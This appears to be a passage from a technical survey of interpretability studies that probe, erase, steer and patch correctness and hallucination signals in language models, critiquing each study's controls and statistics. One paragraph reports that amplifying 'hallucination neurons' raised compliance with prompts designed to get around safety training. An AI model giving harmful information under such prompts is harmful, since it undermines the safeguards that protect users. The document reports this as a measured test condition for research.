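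After Jiang projected out the first probe's direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's in 58 of the 60 models. In the transformer trained on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. In Mamba trained on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Both exceptions were Mamba models trained on Parity, and only one of them lost much accuracy. For tasks with more than two classes, deleting all the directions that the probe used did not remove the information either. This fits the derivation above, because those directions also don't match the differences between class averages.

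Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions, starting at the first layer where the probe came close to its best accuracy. The effect on the model is a relative drop:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A drop of 1 means the model does no better than chance, which is 0.50 for Parity and 0.17 for S₃. The table gives averages over four training runs.

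| Task | Model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Drop, INLP | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| S₃ | Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
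| S₃ | Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| S₃ | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| S₃ | LSTM | 100 | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| S₃ | GRU | 100 | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

Deleting one direction had reduced the models' performance on these two tasks by 0 to 4.9 percent. INLP reduced it by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations. Someone relying on the single-direction result alone would have concluded that the models did not need the state.

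The size of this reversal is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives much larger single-direction drops on Parity, 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer. The paper does not explain the difference, but the refit result does not depend on it.

The large drops were also nearly inevitable. In most of these models, Jiang erased the state after the last of the four layers, where only a normalisation step and the output layer remain. The state is the answer the model has to output, and the output layer is a linear classifier, so if no linear classifier can find the state, the output layer will usually fail too. These cases are still a useful test of the method, because we know in advance that the model needs the information, and single-direction ablation missed it. But models don't normally output a correctness label, so erasing that information may not cause a similar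 drop.

Some of the erasures were incomplete. In the LSTM trained on Parity, a new probe still reached 86 percent accuracy after the erasure, although the model had lost nearly all of its own accuracy. The erasure removed the form of the signal that the model's output layer uses but left much of the information. By Jiang's own argument, the drop in the model's accuracy therefore cannot establish necessity.

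One Mamba model shows the opposite pattern. After INLP removed 23 directions, a new linear probe failed, scoring 0.514 on Parity, but the model's accuracy did not fall, so the model had not lost the information. The final normalisation step might explain this, since dividing by the activation's length can turn a nonlinear difference into a linear one. Alternatively, the probe may have missed a weak signal that the output layer could use.

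The bracket task is more informative about later computation because Jiang erased the state at earlier layers. INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in all five types of model, and removing 100 random directions out of 128 already lowered performance by 0.31 to 0.64, so Jiang compared the results at 32 directions. Removing INLP's directions lowered performance by 0.83 in the transformer, 0.56 in Mamba and 0.67 in Mamba-2, compared with 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 for random directions. The LSTM and GRU also lost more under INLP, but removing random directions lowered their performance by 0.28 and 0.14. The random subspaces matched INLP's in dimension but not in activation variance, so part of the gap may arise because INLP disturbed the activations more.

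### Wider, pretrained models

Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models with 768 coordinates, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Removing up to 256 directions on Parity lowered the score by 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random directions. A new probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 models before INLP reached the limit.

Jiang attributes this to wider models storing the state more redundantly, and treats the drops as a lower bound on the damage complete erasure would do. But INLP may instead need hundreds of directions because it removes probe directions, which become harder to estimate as the number of coordinates grows. Parity is a yes-or-no label, so removing one direction is enough to erase it linearly at any width. A more precise eraser might remove all the linear information and do less damage, so the true damage could be smaller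 or larger than the measured drops. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would separate these explanations. LEACE would need to remove one direction for Parity, at most five for S₃ and at most ten for brackets, and removing that few random directions should do little harm.

The pretrained models also show that the layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the one where ablation does the most damage. The table gives single-direction results for brackets, with layers numbered from 0.

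| Model | Best layer for the probe | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

The gap between the best layer for probing and the layer most sensitive to ablation is clearest for Mamba. The largest drops vary widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 23 points, so the exact layers are uncertain. On Parity, both peaks were at the last layer of Pythia-160M, with a drop of only 3.6 percent. These ablations measure each layer's sensitivity to losing a single direction, and a full erasure might give a different profile. Still, a researcher who ablates only the best layer for a correctness probe could miss the layers where the model is most sensitive.

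Three technical details can produce a misleading zero even before the refit check:

- If the researcher standardises the coordinates before training, the probe's weights have to be divided by the standard deviations to give a direction in the original activation. This enlarges the weights of coordinates that barely vary. In Mamba-130M on Parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it changed almost nothing.
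- The probe and the ablation must use the same vector. Some software returns the last layer's activation after normalisation, while the ablation edits it before normalisation.
- Several layers can tie for the best probe score. In four-layer Mamba models trained on brackets, ties put the ablation at layer 2 in two runs, with drops of 0.12 to 0.14, and at layer 3 in the other two, with no drop. Jiang now takes the earliest layer within half a point of the best.

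### Erasing the correctness signal

Cho and colleagues applied erasure to correctness itself. They used RLACE, which searches for a projection that minimizes the accuracy of the best linear probe, and separately ran 32 rounds of INLP. The table gives the AUROC for supplied answers to TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | Intact | After RLACE, one direction | After INLP, 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
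| GPT-2 Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |

Removing one RLACE direction was more effective than 32 rounds of INLP in every model. The theory predicts this if RLACE found something close to the mean difference while INLP kept removing probe directions. The two methods may also have been evaluated differently. The paper does not report whether the scores after RLACE come from a new probe tested on new questions. If they come from the old probe, or from the examples used to fit the eraser, a score near 0.5 would be much weaker evidence that the information was removed.

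Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not limit how many dimensions the signal has, since removing one direction can linearly erase any yes-or-no label. They also say the gradual decline under INLP is consistent with a signal in a few directions. But the INLP result is no evidence for a small subspace, since the three larger models still had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75 after 32 rounds. Nor is it good evidence against one, because INLP can need many rounds to remove a single mean difference.

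They conclude that the subspace is "necessary for detection and not a redundant correlate". The claim that it is not a redundant correlate does not follow, because a successful eraser would bring detection to chance even if the model never used the signal. The scores in the table measure only how well the eraser worked.

Testing whether the model needs the signal would take little extra work. For their steering experiment, Cho and colleagues already intervened on Qwen2 7B at layer 20 while it answered 617 held-out questions. They could rerun those questions with the correctness direction erased and compare the answers with those given when random directions of similar variance are erased. The eraser and the refit check should use the model's own answers, because the subspace fitted to supplied answers was much worse at predicting the model's own mistakes. The prompt should also let the model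 decline to answer.

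## Changing the signal to see whether the answer changes

Erasing a signal tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers change its value and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. If raising a supposed correctness signal makes a model give more true answers or decline fewer questions, something in the later layers responds to the change.

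### Steering, patching and swapping

Steering adds a fixed amount of a direction to the activation while the model runs. For a unit vector w and a strength α, the rule is:

h ← h + αw

Every input gets the same push, whatever its original value along w. A large push can take the activation outside the range the model normally produces. Suppose correct and incorrect cases differ by 2 units along w, but the behaviour changes only at α = 40. Later layers then respond to the direction only when the push is 20 times the natural difference.

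Activation patching uses values that the model itself produced. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copies part of the source's activation into the base run. To copy only the component along w, the rule is:

h_base ← h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)w

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (5, 5) and h_source = (0, 5). Their components along w are 7 and 4. Replacing the base's component with the source's gives the patched activation (5, 5) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6), which has a component of 4. If the base answer moves towards the source answer, the copied component is enough to cause that change in this context. The patched activation can be unusual, because it combines one value from the source with everything else from the base.

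Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to swap. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about an intermediate result and what the model should answer if that result changed. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, give the swap as:

h_base ← (I − QᵀQ)h_base + QᵀQ h_source

The k rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The first term keeps the part of the base activation that lies outside the subspace, and the second adds the part of the source activation that lies inside it. Training adjusts Q to make the model's answers after a swap match those the hypothesis predicts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. A high score on new pairs is evidence that the subspace can control the intermediate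 result. A high score on the training pairs is much weaker evidence, because training searches for a subspace that has this effect on them.

### Steering on common misconceptions

Cho and colleagues fitted a direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and used it to steer Qwen2-7B on the other 617. They scaled the direction to 5 percent of the average activation length and added it after layer 20 at every token, with strengths from −5 to 5. The largest vector they added appears to be about a quarter of the average activation length. The error rate was 56 percent without steering, 61 percent at strength −5 and 52 percent at strength 5.

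The reported effect of 9.1 points is the difference between the two extremes. Compared with the unsteered model, the best setting lowered the error rate by only about 4 points, or roughly 25 wrong answers. If we treat the answers in each condition as independent, the standard error of a difference is about 2.8 points. The 9.1-point difference is therefore clearly larger than noise, but the 4-point improvement is not. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise.

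They repeated the experiment on five other models. The last three columns give the drop in the error rate, in percentage points, between strengths of −5 and 5.

| Model | Errors without steering | Learned direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 56% | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 72% | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65% | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
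| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57% | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The abstract reports 9.1 points for all six models, but the effects range from 2.8 to 10.0. Gemma's effect is no larger than one standard error. The paper reports a "specificity" of 7.3 points for Gemma, which is the learned effect minus the orthogonal control's effect, but most of that comes from the control, which raised the error rate by 4.5 points.

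The two controls are also nearly the same experiment, because the orthogonal direction is the random direction with its component along the learned direction removed. In a space of 3,584 coordinates, that component is typically about one sixtieth of the vector's length. Each model therefore has, in effect, one random control, which is too few to rule out chance for that model. The evidence is stronger across the six models together, because the learned direction reduced errors more than the random one in all six. If the two directions were equally good, the chance of that result would be 1 in 64.

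The grading is a bigger concern. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the reference list of true answers than with the list of false ones. Many true answers in TruthfulQA deny a popular belief, so a direction that makes the model more cautious or more inclined to say "no" could improve the score without making the model more accurate. In a separate test on 300 questions, this word-overlap grader agreed poorly with a language model judge, so Cho and colleagues declined to report a detection score for free-form answers. Their steering result depends on the same kind of grading. Human grading of the steered answers would show how much of the effect is real.

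### Two experiments that found no steering effect

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction for a model whose probes could predict success to some extent. Four came from probes or averages:

- the probe's weights
- the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful answers
- the probe's weights, rescaled to a set size
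- the gradient of a probe's score

The other three were adapters, small trained components that compute a push. Kirin derived one from a classifier, trained another to raise the score of the correct answer, and trained the third with reinforcement learning based on whether the final answer was right.

None of the seven consistently improved the model's answers. The adapter trained by reinforcement learning earned more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks with four answers each, the model got 23 of 48 answers right with it. The model got 22 right when steered with a random direction of the same size, and 21 without steering.

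Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, used a much more accurate probe. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A linear probe at the token that ends the model's reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the next answer would be right. They then pushed the activation at that token along the probe's direction and let the model continue.

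| Push, as a multiple of the average activation length | Accuracy, probe direction | Accuracy, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% |

The result is too weak to establish Yeung and Ramaswamy's conclusion that the probe is "a reader, not a controller". With 97 attempts per condition, the standard error of a difference is about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Qwen2-7B. Accuracy also fell by only 3 points under random pushes twice as long as the activation itself, which is surprising because a push that large swamps the activation's original contents. The answer therefore seems to depend very little on this activation, probably because the model has already written its equation in the reasoning and can copy it from there. In that case, pushing the activation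 in any direction could have little effect, even if the model had used a correctness signal earlier.

The designs differ enough to explain the conflicting results:

| Study | Where the push applies | Largest push | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Every token | About 25% of the average length | 617 questions |
| Kirin | Last token of the prompt | 0.016 per coordinate (root mean square) | 6 to 12 tasks in the tests that list a number of tasks |
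| Yeung and Ramaswamy | One token after the reasoning | 200% of the average length | 97 attempts |

Kirin's pushes were probably the smallest. If a typical coordinate had a size of 1, the largest push would be 1.6 percent of the activation's length. The effect also faded after about 32 tokens, while the logic answers in the same study could be up to 448 tokens long. The tests were far too small to detect a modest gain. Detecting a drop in errors from 56 to 52 percent four times out of five would take about 2,400 independent answers per condition.

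A larger comparison in the same paper gives weak evidence of an effect. Kirin trained a model to respond to a fixed direction and, as a baseline, also added the direction to the untrained model. On 90 questions with four answers each, the untrained model was right 55.3 percent of the time with the direction and 50.8 percent without it. The paper gives no interval for this difference, which could be due to chance. The training did not help, since adding the direction changed the trained model's success rate by only 0.8 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.0.

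### Why a good probe can steer badly

A probe's weights can be a poor steering direction even when the model uses the signal. The best probe direction is S⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class averages and S⁻¹ corrects for noise. Steering is meant to move incorrect cases towards the correct ones, so the direction for steering is δ, without the correction.

In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, δ was (1, 0) and the best probe weights, as a unit vector, were (0.78, −0.62). Suppose a later layer reads the sum of the two coordinates. Steering one unit along δ raises the sum by 1. Steering one unit along the probe direction raises the probe's score more than this, but raises the sum by only 0.16.

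Marks and Tegmark found a difference of this kind in Llama 2, where difference-of-means directions changed true-or-false judgements more than logistic-regression directions did. This difference cannot fully explain Kirin's results, because Kirin tried both kinds of direction and neither helped. The two directions were 84 degrees apart, so the tests were nearly independent.

As in ablation experiments, accuracy can be the wrong thing to measure when steering, because a signal of how likely an answer is to be right does not contain the right answer. Countdown accuracy is therefore a poor test. TruthfulQA is more promising because a model may have learned both the myth and the fact, so steering could change which one it states. None of these experiments measured whether steering changes how often the model declines to answer questions it would get wrong.

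### A hallucination direction that also changes repetition

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, studied a narrower kind of error, in which a summary contains something the source article does not support. They trained a probe on article summaries written by GPT-4.1 models, some with an invented detail. To steer Gemma 2 2B, they added the probe's direction once, at layer 10, as the model began to summarise a news article. They generated 128 summaries at each steering strength and asked GPT-4.1 to judge them.

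| Strength | Summaries with hallucinations | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 35% | 84% |
| 60 | 86% | Below 5% |

The change in hallucinations is much larger than any effect in TruthfulQA, but the lower hallucination rate may be a side effect of the repetition, because a model that repeats the same phrase has fewer chances to invent a detail. Another result supports this explanation. O'Neill and colleagues ran a probe of the same kind, trained on Gemma 2 9B, over a million passages of ordinary text, and the lowest-scoring passages were consistently repetitive.

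The paper reports no test with a random direction of the same length, so we can't tell how much of either change would come from any push of that size. A fairer comparison would use only summaries without repetition and match them on length and number of claims. If the direction still changed the hallucination rate, that would be good evidence that it affects how closely the model follows its source.

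### Patching the score of an answer option

Multiple-choice questions allow a more precise test because the researcher knows which option the model should choose and can measure the score of every letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained a probe on the activation at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. They then used the rule above to patch only the probe's direction in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B.

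Suppose the original prompt lists "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and the right answer is white. A second prompt swaps either the letters or the texts, so the right answer becomes B. Wong and colleagues copied the correctness component from the original run into the second run and measured:

faithfulness = (patched score − score in second prompt) / (score in original prompt − score in second prompt)

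Each score is the model's raw score for A, the original answer. Faithfulness is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the original score. They matched the options in two ways, by letter and by text.

| Model | What moved | Matched by letter | Matched by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Letter | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Text | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | Letter | 0.45 | 0.05 |
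| Qwen3 8B | Text | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Wong and colleagues suggest that the direction is tied to the letter rather than the text, but there is a simpler explanation. Matching by text copies the value for "white" into "white", which is the right answer in both prompts, so the correctness component should hardly change. Matching by letter copies a high value from "white" into "grey" and a low value from "grey" into "white". This makes the wrong option look right, and the model's preference moves towards that option's letter.

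On this reading, the result is the best evidence in this group that changing a correctness signal is enough to change an answer. The patch used values from the model's own runs and changed only one direction at each option. The effect was large in Llama and moderate in Qwen. However, the signal compares options given in the prompt, so it may differ from a signal of whether the model's own free-form answer is right. The study also lacks a control that patches random directions along which the two prompts differ by a similar amount.

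### A decision that is readable before it controls the answer

Wong and colleagues also trained a four-way probe to identify the winning option after the model had read all four. The probe worked at the line break after the last option, well before the model had to answer. To test whether the probe was detecting the winning text or the winning letter, they reassigned the letters without retraining it. At that line break, the probe still found the position of the winning text but failed to identify its new letter. Near the answer, in late layers, it identified the letter but no longer the position.

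They propose that the model first selects the winning text, then looks up the letter attached to it. Patching the probe's subspace had almost no effect at the line break after the options, but a strong effect at the opening bracket just before the answer letter, where faithfulness exceeded 1.

The early null result does not show that the model does not use its first decision. Even after a patch changed the copy at the final line break, later layers could work out the winner again from the separate options, which still hold their own correctness scores. The previous experiment showed that changing those scores can redirect the answer. The late success is less informative about correctness because the probe there reads the letter the model is about to write, and changing that letter's representation will naturally change the output.

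The same problem affects any correctness probe chosen for its accuracy. The position where the probe is most accurate may hold a copy of the signal that the model doesn't use later, or it may be so close to the output that the probe detects the answer itself. Patching several positions and layers, separately and together, helps distinguish these cases.

### Whether the answer and the probe share a source

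Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked in *SCIURus* whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce the signal that a correctness probe reads. They trained a probe on the last layer to predict what share of 32 sampled answers would be right. They then changed other parts of the model and observed the effect on both the answer and the probe's output.

Their main method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

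1. Run the model normally on a question such as "What is the owner of Google Street View?" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with the embeddings of "Google Street View" set to zero.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but restore one saved activation from the normal run.

Let m be the model's probability for the first token of the correct answer, and p the probe's output. If both depend on the same parts of the model, restoring an activation should recover the same fraction of each:

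(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_normal − m_damaged) = (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_normal − p_damaged)

For example, suppose the damage lowers m from 0.8 to 0.1 and p from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring an activation raises p to 0.6, recovering half of its loss, the formula predicts that m will rise to 0.45. Across eight models, these predictions usually explained more than 60 percent of the variance in m. When Teplica and colleagues instead deleted whole attention or MLP layers, changes in the probe explained a median of 33 percent of the variance in accuracy. The variance explained was greater than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

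They conclude that models produce answers and uncertainty in largely the same places. A shared source doesn't show that the answer depends on the probe's signal. Removing the question's subject takes away information that both the answer and the uncertainty need, so restoring the subject should restore both. A model could recall a fact and leave behind a trace of how easily it did so. Damaging recall would then change both the answer and the trace, but overwriting only the trace might not change the answer.

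The causal tracing also excluded questions on which the model gave the correct first token a probability of 5 percent or less, because restoring activations cannot recover an answer the model did not have to begin with. The excluded questions include those the model got wrong most confidently, where a separate error signal would be easiest to see. Patching only the probe's direction, as Wong and colleagues did, would test the signal itself.

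### A swap that changes only a classifier

Cho and colleagues used DAS to estimate how many dimensions the causal signal occupies. They learned subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions for five models, using pairs of correct and incorrect answers as the two inputs. Scores were best with one to five dimensions, and the researchers conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five.

Their appendix shows that they applied the swap to saved activations rather than to a running model, and trained the swap to flip a classifier's prediction. The result therefore shows what the classifier uses, but not whether the model would have changed its answer.

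A single dimension did almost as well as the best setting in all five models:

| Model | One dimension | Best score | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

These scores are AUROCs, so they don't give the share of swaps that flipped the prediction. If the classifier is linear, one dimension must be enough, however many the model uses to represent correctness, because swapping the component along w gives the base activation exactly the source's score. To bound the number of dimensions the model uses, the researchers would have to insert the swapped activations into the running model and record how its answers change.

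### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a swap that changes the model's answer as expected can be misleading, because it may work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

A small model shows how. It receives a number x and stores it in three coordinates:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

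The output is x. Coordinate 1 holds x, but the output doesn't depend on it. Coordinate 2 can affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only coordinate 3 normally carries x to the output.

Next, we swap the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2. If x is 1 in the base and −1 in the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). The swap adds (−1, −1, 0) to the base activation, giving (0, −1, 1). The output is then 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as the source's answer. The swap succeeds even though it leaves coordinate 3, the only one the model normally uses, unchanged. It uses information from coordinate 1 to make coordinate 2 nonzero.

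The same thing could happen with a correctness signal. A probe might find a by-product that no later layer uses. A search such as DAS could then combine it with a direction that affects the answer but doesn't normally vary with correctness, and swapping activations along the combined direction could change the answer as predicted.

To check for this, a researcher can split the direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they read, then swap each part separately. In the small model, swapping either coordinate alone has no effect, because nothing reads coordinate 1 and coordinate 2 is zero in both runs. A real signal should keep much of its effect without the part that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction of this kind inside an MLP of the smallest GPT-2 on the name-completion task. They also describe a successful case of subspace patching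 on the same task, so they do not reject the method in general.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree with this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

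The first objection limits what the check can prove. A direction in a real model will usually have some component that the next layer largely ignores, so finding one is not a problem in itself. The important questions are how much of the effect survives without that component and whether the rest of the direction normally varies with the signal. The warning applies most directly to DAS, which searches for directions that change the output. A probe's direction is less likely to act through a dormant pathway, because probe training does not select for an effect on the output.

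### Predicting correctness from the mechanism

Huang and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with an intermediate result that a model is known to use and then checking whether the model computes it properly on a new question. If it does, they predict that the answer is right.

One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The right answer is "yes" if the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one. A model that solves the task systematically should represent the results of these comparisons somewhere, and DAS can find the subspace V that holds them. The researchers then use a method called counterfactual simulation:

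1. Run the model on a new question and save its answer y and the contents of V.
2. Choose k other questions that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Run the model on each of them with the contents of V replaced by those from the new question.
4. Measure how much probability the model now gives to y.

For a one-token answer, this gives a score of:

score = (1/k) Σᵢ log P(y | question i, with V from the new question)

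A high score means that the contents of V produce the same answer in many different contexts, which suggests that the model used its normal method. A low score means that the original answer probably depended on something else, such as an irrelevant detail of the prompt. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the new question.

Their second method, value probing, trains a classifier to distinguish the possible values of the intermediate result. An activation close to the boundary between two values suggests that the model has not computed the result clearly, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

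Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, including name completion, price comparison and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They fitted the methods on familiar questions, then changed details that should not affect the solution, such as the currency sign (from dollar to lira) or the language of the names. The methods did about as well as output confidence or slightly better on familiar questions, and did better than both output confidence and ordinary probes on the changed ones. Counterfactual simulation, the best method, improved the average AUROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods.

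Causal tests are useful in practice because a feature that the model uses to compute its answer is more likely to remain informative when the data change than one that only predicted correctness in the training data.

The method requires researchers to know at least part of the mechanism before they start, which is realistic for comparing prices but much harder for open-ended questions. It can also miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model firmly associates a person with the wrong birth year, the contents of V will produce the same wrong answer in every context, so the score will be high.

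The intermediate result is also different from a correctness signal. In the price task, V holds the outcome of a comparison. The researchers infer from its behaviour whether the answer is right, but the model does not have to represent that judgement anywhere.

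## Hallucination neurons: a claim and its replications

The best-replicated claim that a few units track a model's errors concerns neurons inside the MLPs (feed-forward layers), not coordinates of the residual stream. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict when a model will hallucinate, and that changing these neurons changes how readily the model goes along with false or harmful requests. Two other groups have since repeated parts of the work, with conflicting causal results.

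The experiments are still relevant to the residual stream because each MLP neuron writes to it along a fixed direction. If neuron j has activation z_j and output weight vector w_j, it adds z_j w_j to the stream. Multiplying the activation by α changes the stream by (α − 1)z_j w_j, which amounts to steering along w_j with a strength that depends on the input.

### How the method selects neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever declining. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer. At each token, they scored every neuron by the size of its contribution to the MLP's output, a measure called CETT:

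CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖MLP output‖ = |z_j| ‖w_j‖ / ‖MLP output‖

For example, a neuron with an activation of 0.4 and output weights of length 1.5, in an MLP whose output has length 12, scores 0.05. An activation of −0.4 would give the same score, although the neuron would then push the residual stream in the opposite direction. The score also doesn't measure whether any later layer uses the neuron's output.

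Each response gave two training examples, one with the scores averaged over the answer tokens and one with the scores averaged over all other tokens. Only the answer-token examples from wrong responses were labelled 1. An L1-penalised logistic regression set most weights to zero, and the "H-neurons" are the neurons with positive weights.

This labelling was meant to exclude neurons that are active throughout a response. But two thirds of the examples labelled 0 come from non-answer tokens, so a neuron that responds to any name or date, right or wrong, still helps the classifier. Some of the selected neurons may therefore detect answers in general.

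The choice of penalty strength matters for the causal tests. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This procedure favours neurons that can be suppressed without lowering the model's TriviaQA performance.

### How well the neurons predict errors

The method kept between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand in six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. It kept about 9 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 35 in Gemma 3 4B and 160 in Mistral 7B. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models on test sets with equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses.

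| Test questions | Selected neurons | Same number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 63–72% | 53–60% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| Invented things | 43–97% | 51–81% |

The questions in the last set are about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. The only faithful response is to say that the thing doesn't exist or to decline, so a classifier can succeed by distinguishing answers from refusals. That may be why even random neurons reached 81 percent in Mistral 7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected neurons did worse than chance on this set.

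The random control shows that selection helps when the classifier can use only a few neurons, but Gao and colleagues did not test larger random sets.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, compared selected neurons with random sets, using activations from before the answer begins in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by how far its average activation, measured relative to its input, differed between truthful and hallucinated cases, multiplied by the length of its output weights. They ranked the neurons on one set of facts and tested them on others. On TriviaQA, sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons distinguished truthful from hallucinated cases better than the average random set from the same layers in every model. On TruthfulQA, they never outperformed the random average in Qwen. With several thousand neurons, random sets did slightly better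 than selected ones on the facts used for the ranking (average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.83, against 0.74 to 0.83). The lowest-ranked neurons scored only 0.51 to 0.52, so the signal is widespread but not present in every neuron. Derogar Odolou and colleagues did not intervene on the models and make no causal claim.

We also learn little about the model from the number of neurons that an L1 probe keeps, because that number depends on the penalty strength, the number of examples and the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gao and colleagues kept about 9 of 459,000 neurons. Vankadaru and colleagues, who predicted errors on medical questions, kept 3,046 of the 14,336 neurons in a single layer of the same model.

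### Scaling the neurons

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of what they call over-compliance:

- accepting a false premise, as in a question about the feathers of cats
- adopting false information given in the prompt
- changing a correct answer to a wrong one after the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
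- giving harmful information in response to prompts designed to get around safety training

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 percentage points over the whole range. Some curves did not rise steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the rate of abandoning correct answers first rose and then fell.

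Gao and colleagues describe random neurons as a control only for detection, so part of the effect of amplification could come from disturbing the model in any way. Three of the four measures would probably rise if amplification simply damaged the model, because a damaged model might miss false premises, switch to wrong answers more often and refuse less often. The second measure counts how often the model gives the answer that the false text supports. Damage should make the model worse at reading that text, so an increase in this measure is better evidence of a specific effect. Scaling random neurons by the same factors would be a more direct check.

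The four tests measure compliance, not how often the model makes things up when it answers an ordinary question. They are linked to hallucination because the same neurons predict both. The paper concludes that simply suppressing or amplifying these neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

### Other subjects and a null result

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied the method to six domains in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their contribution score left out the division by the size of the MLP's output. They trained a classifier on each domain and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and AUROC dropped across domains in every model.

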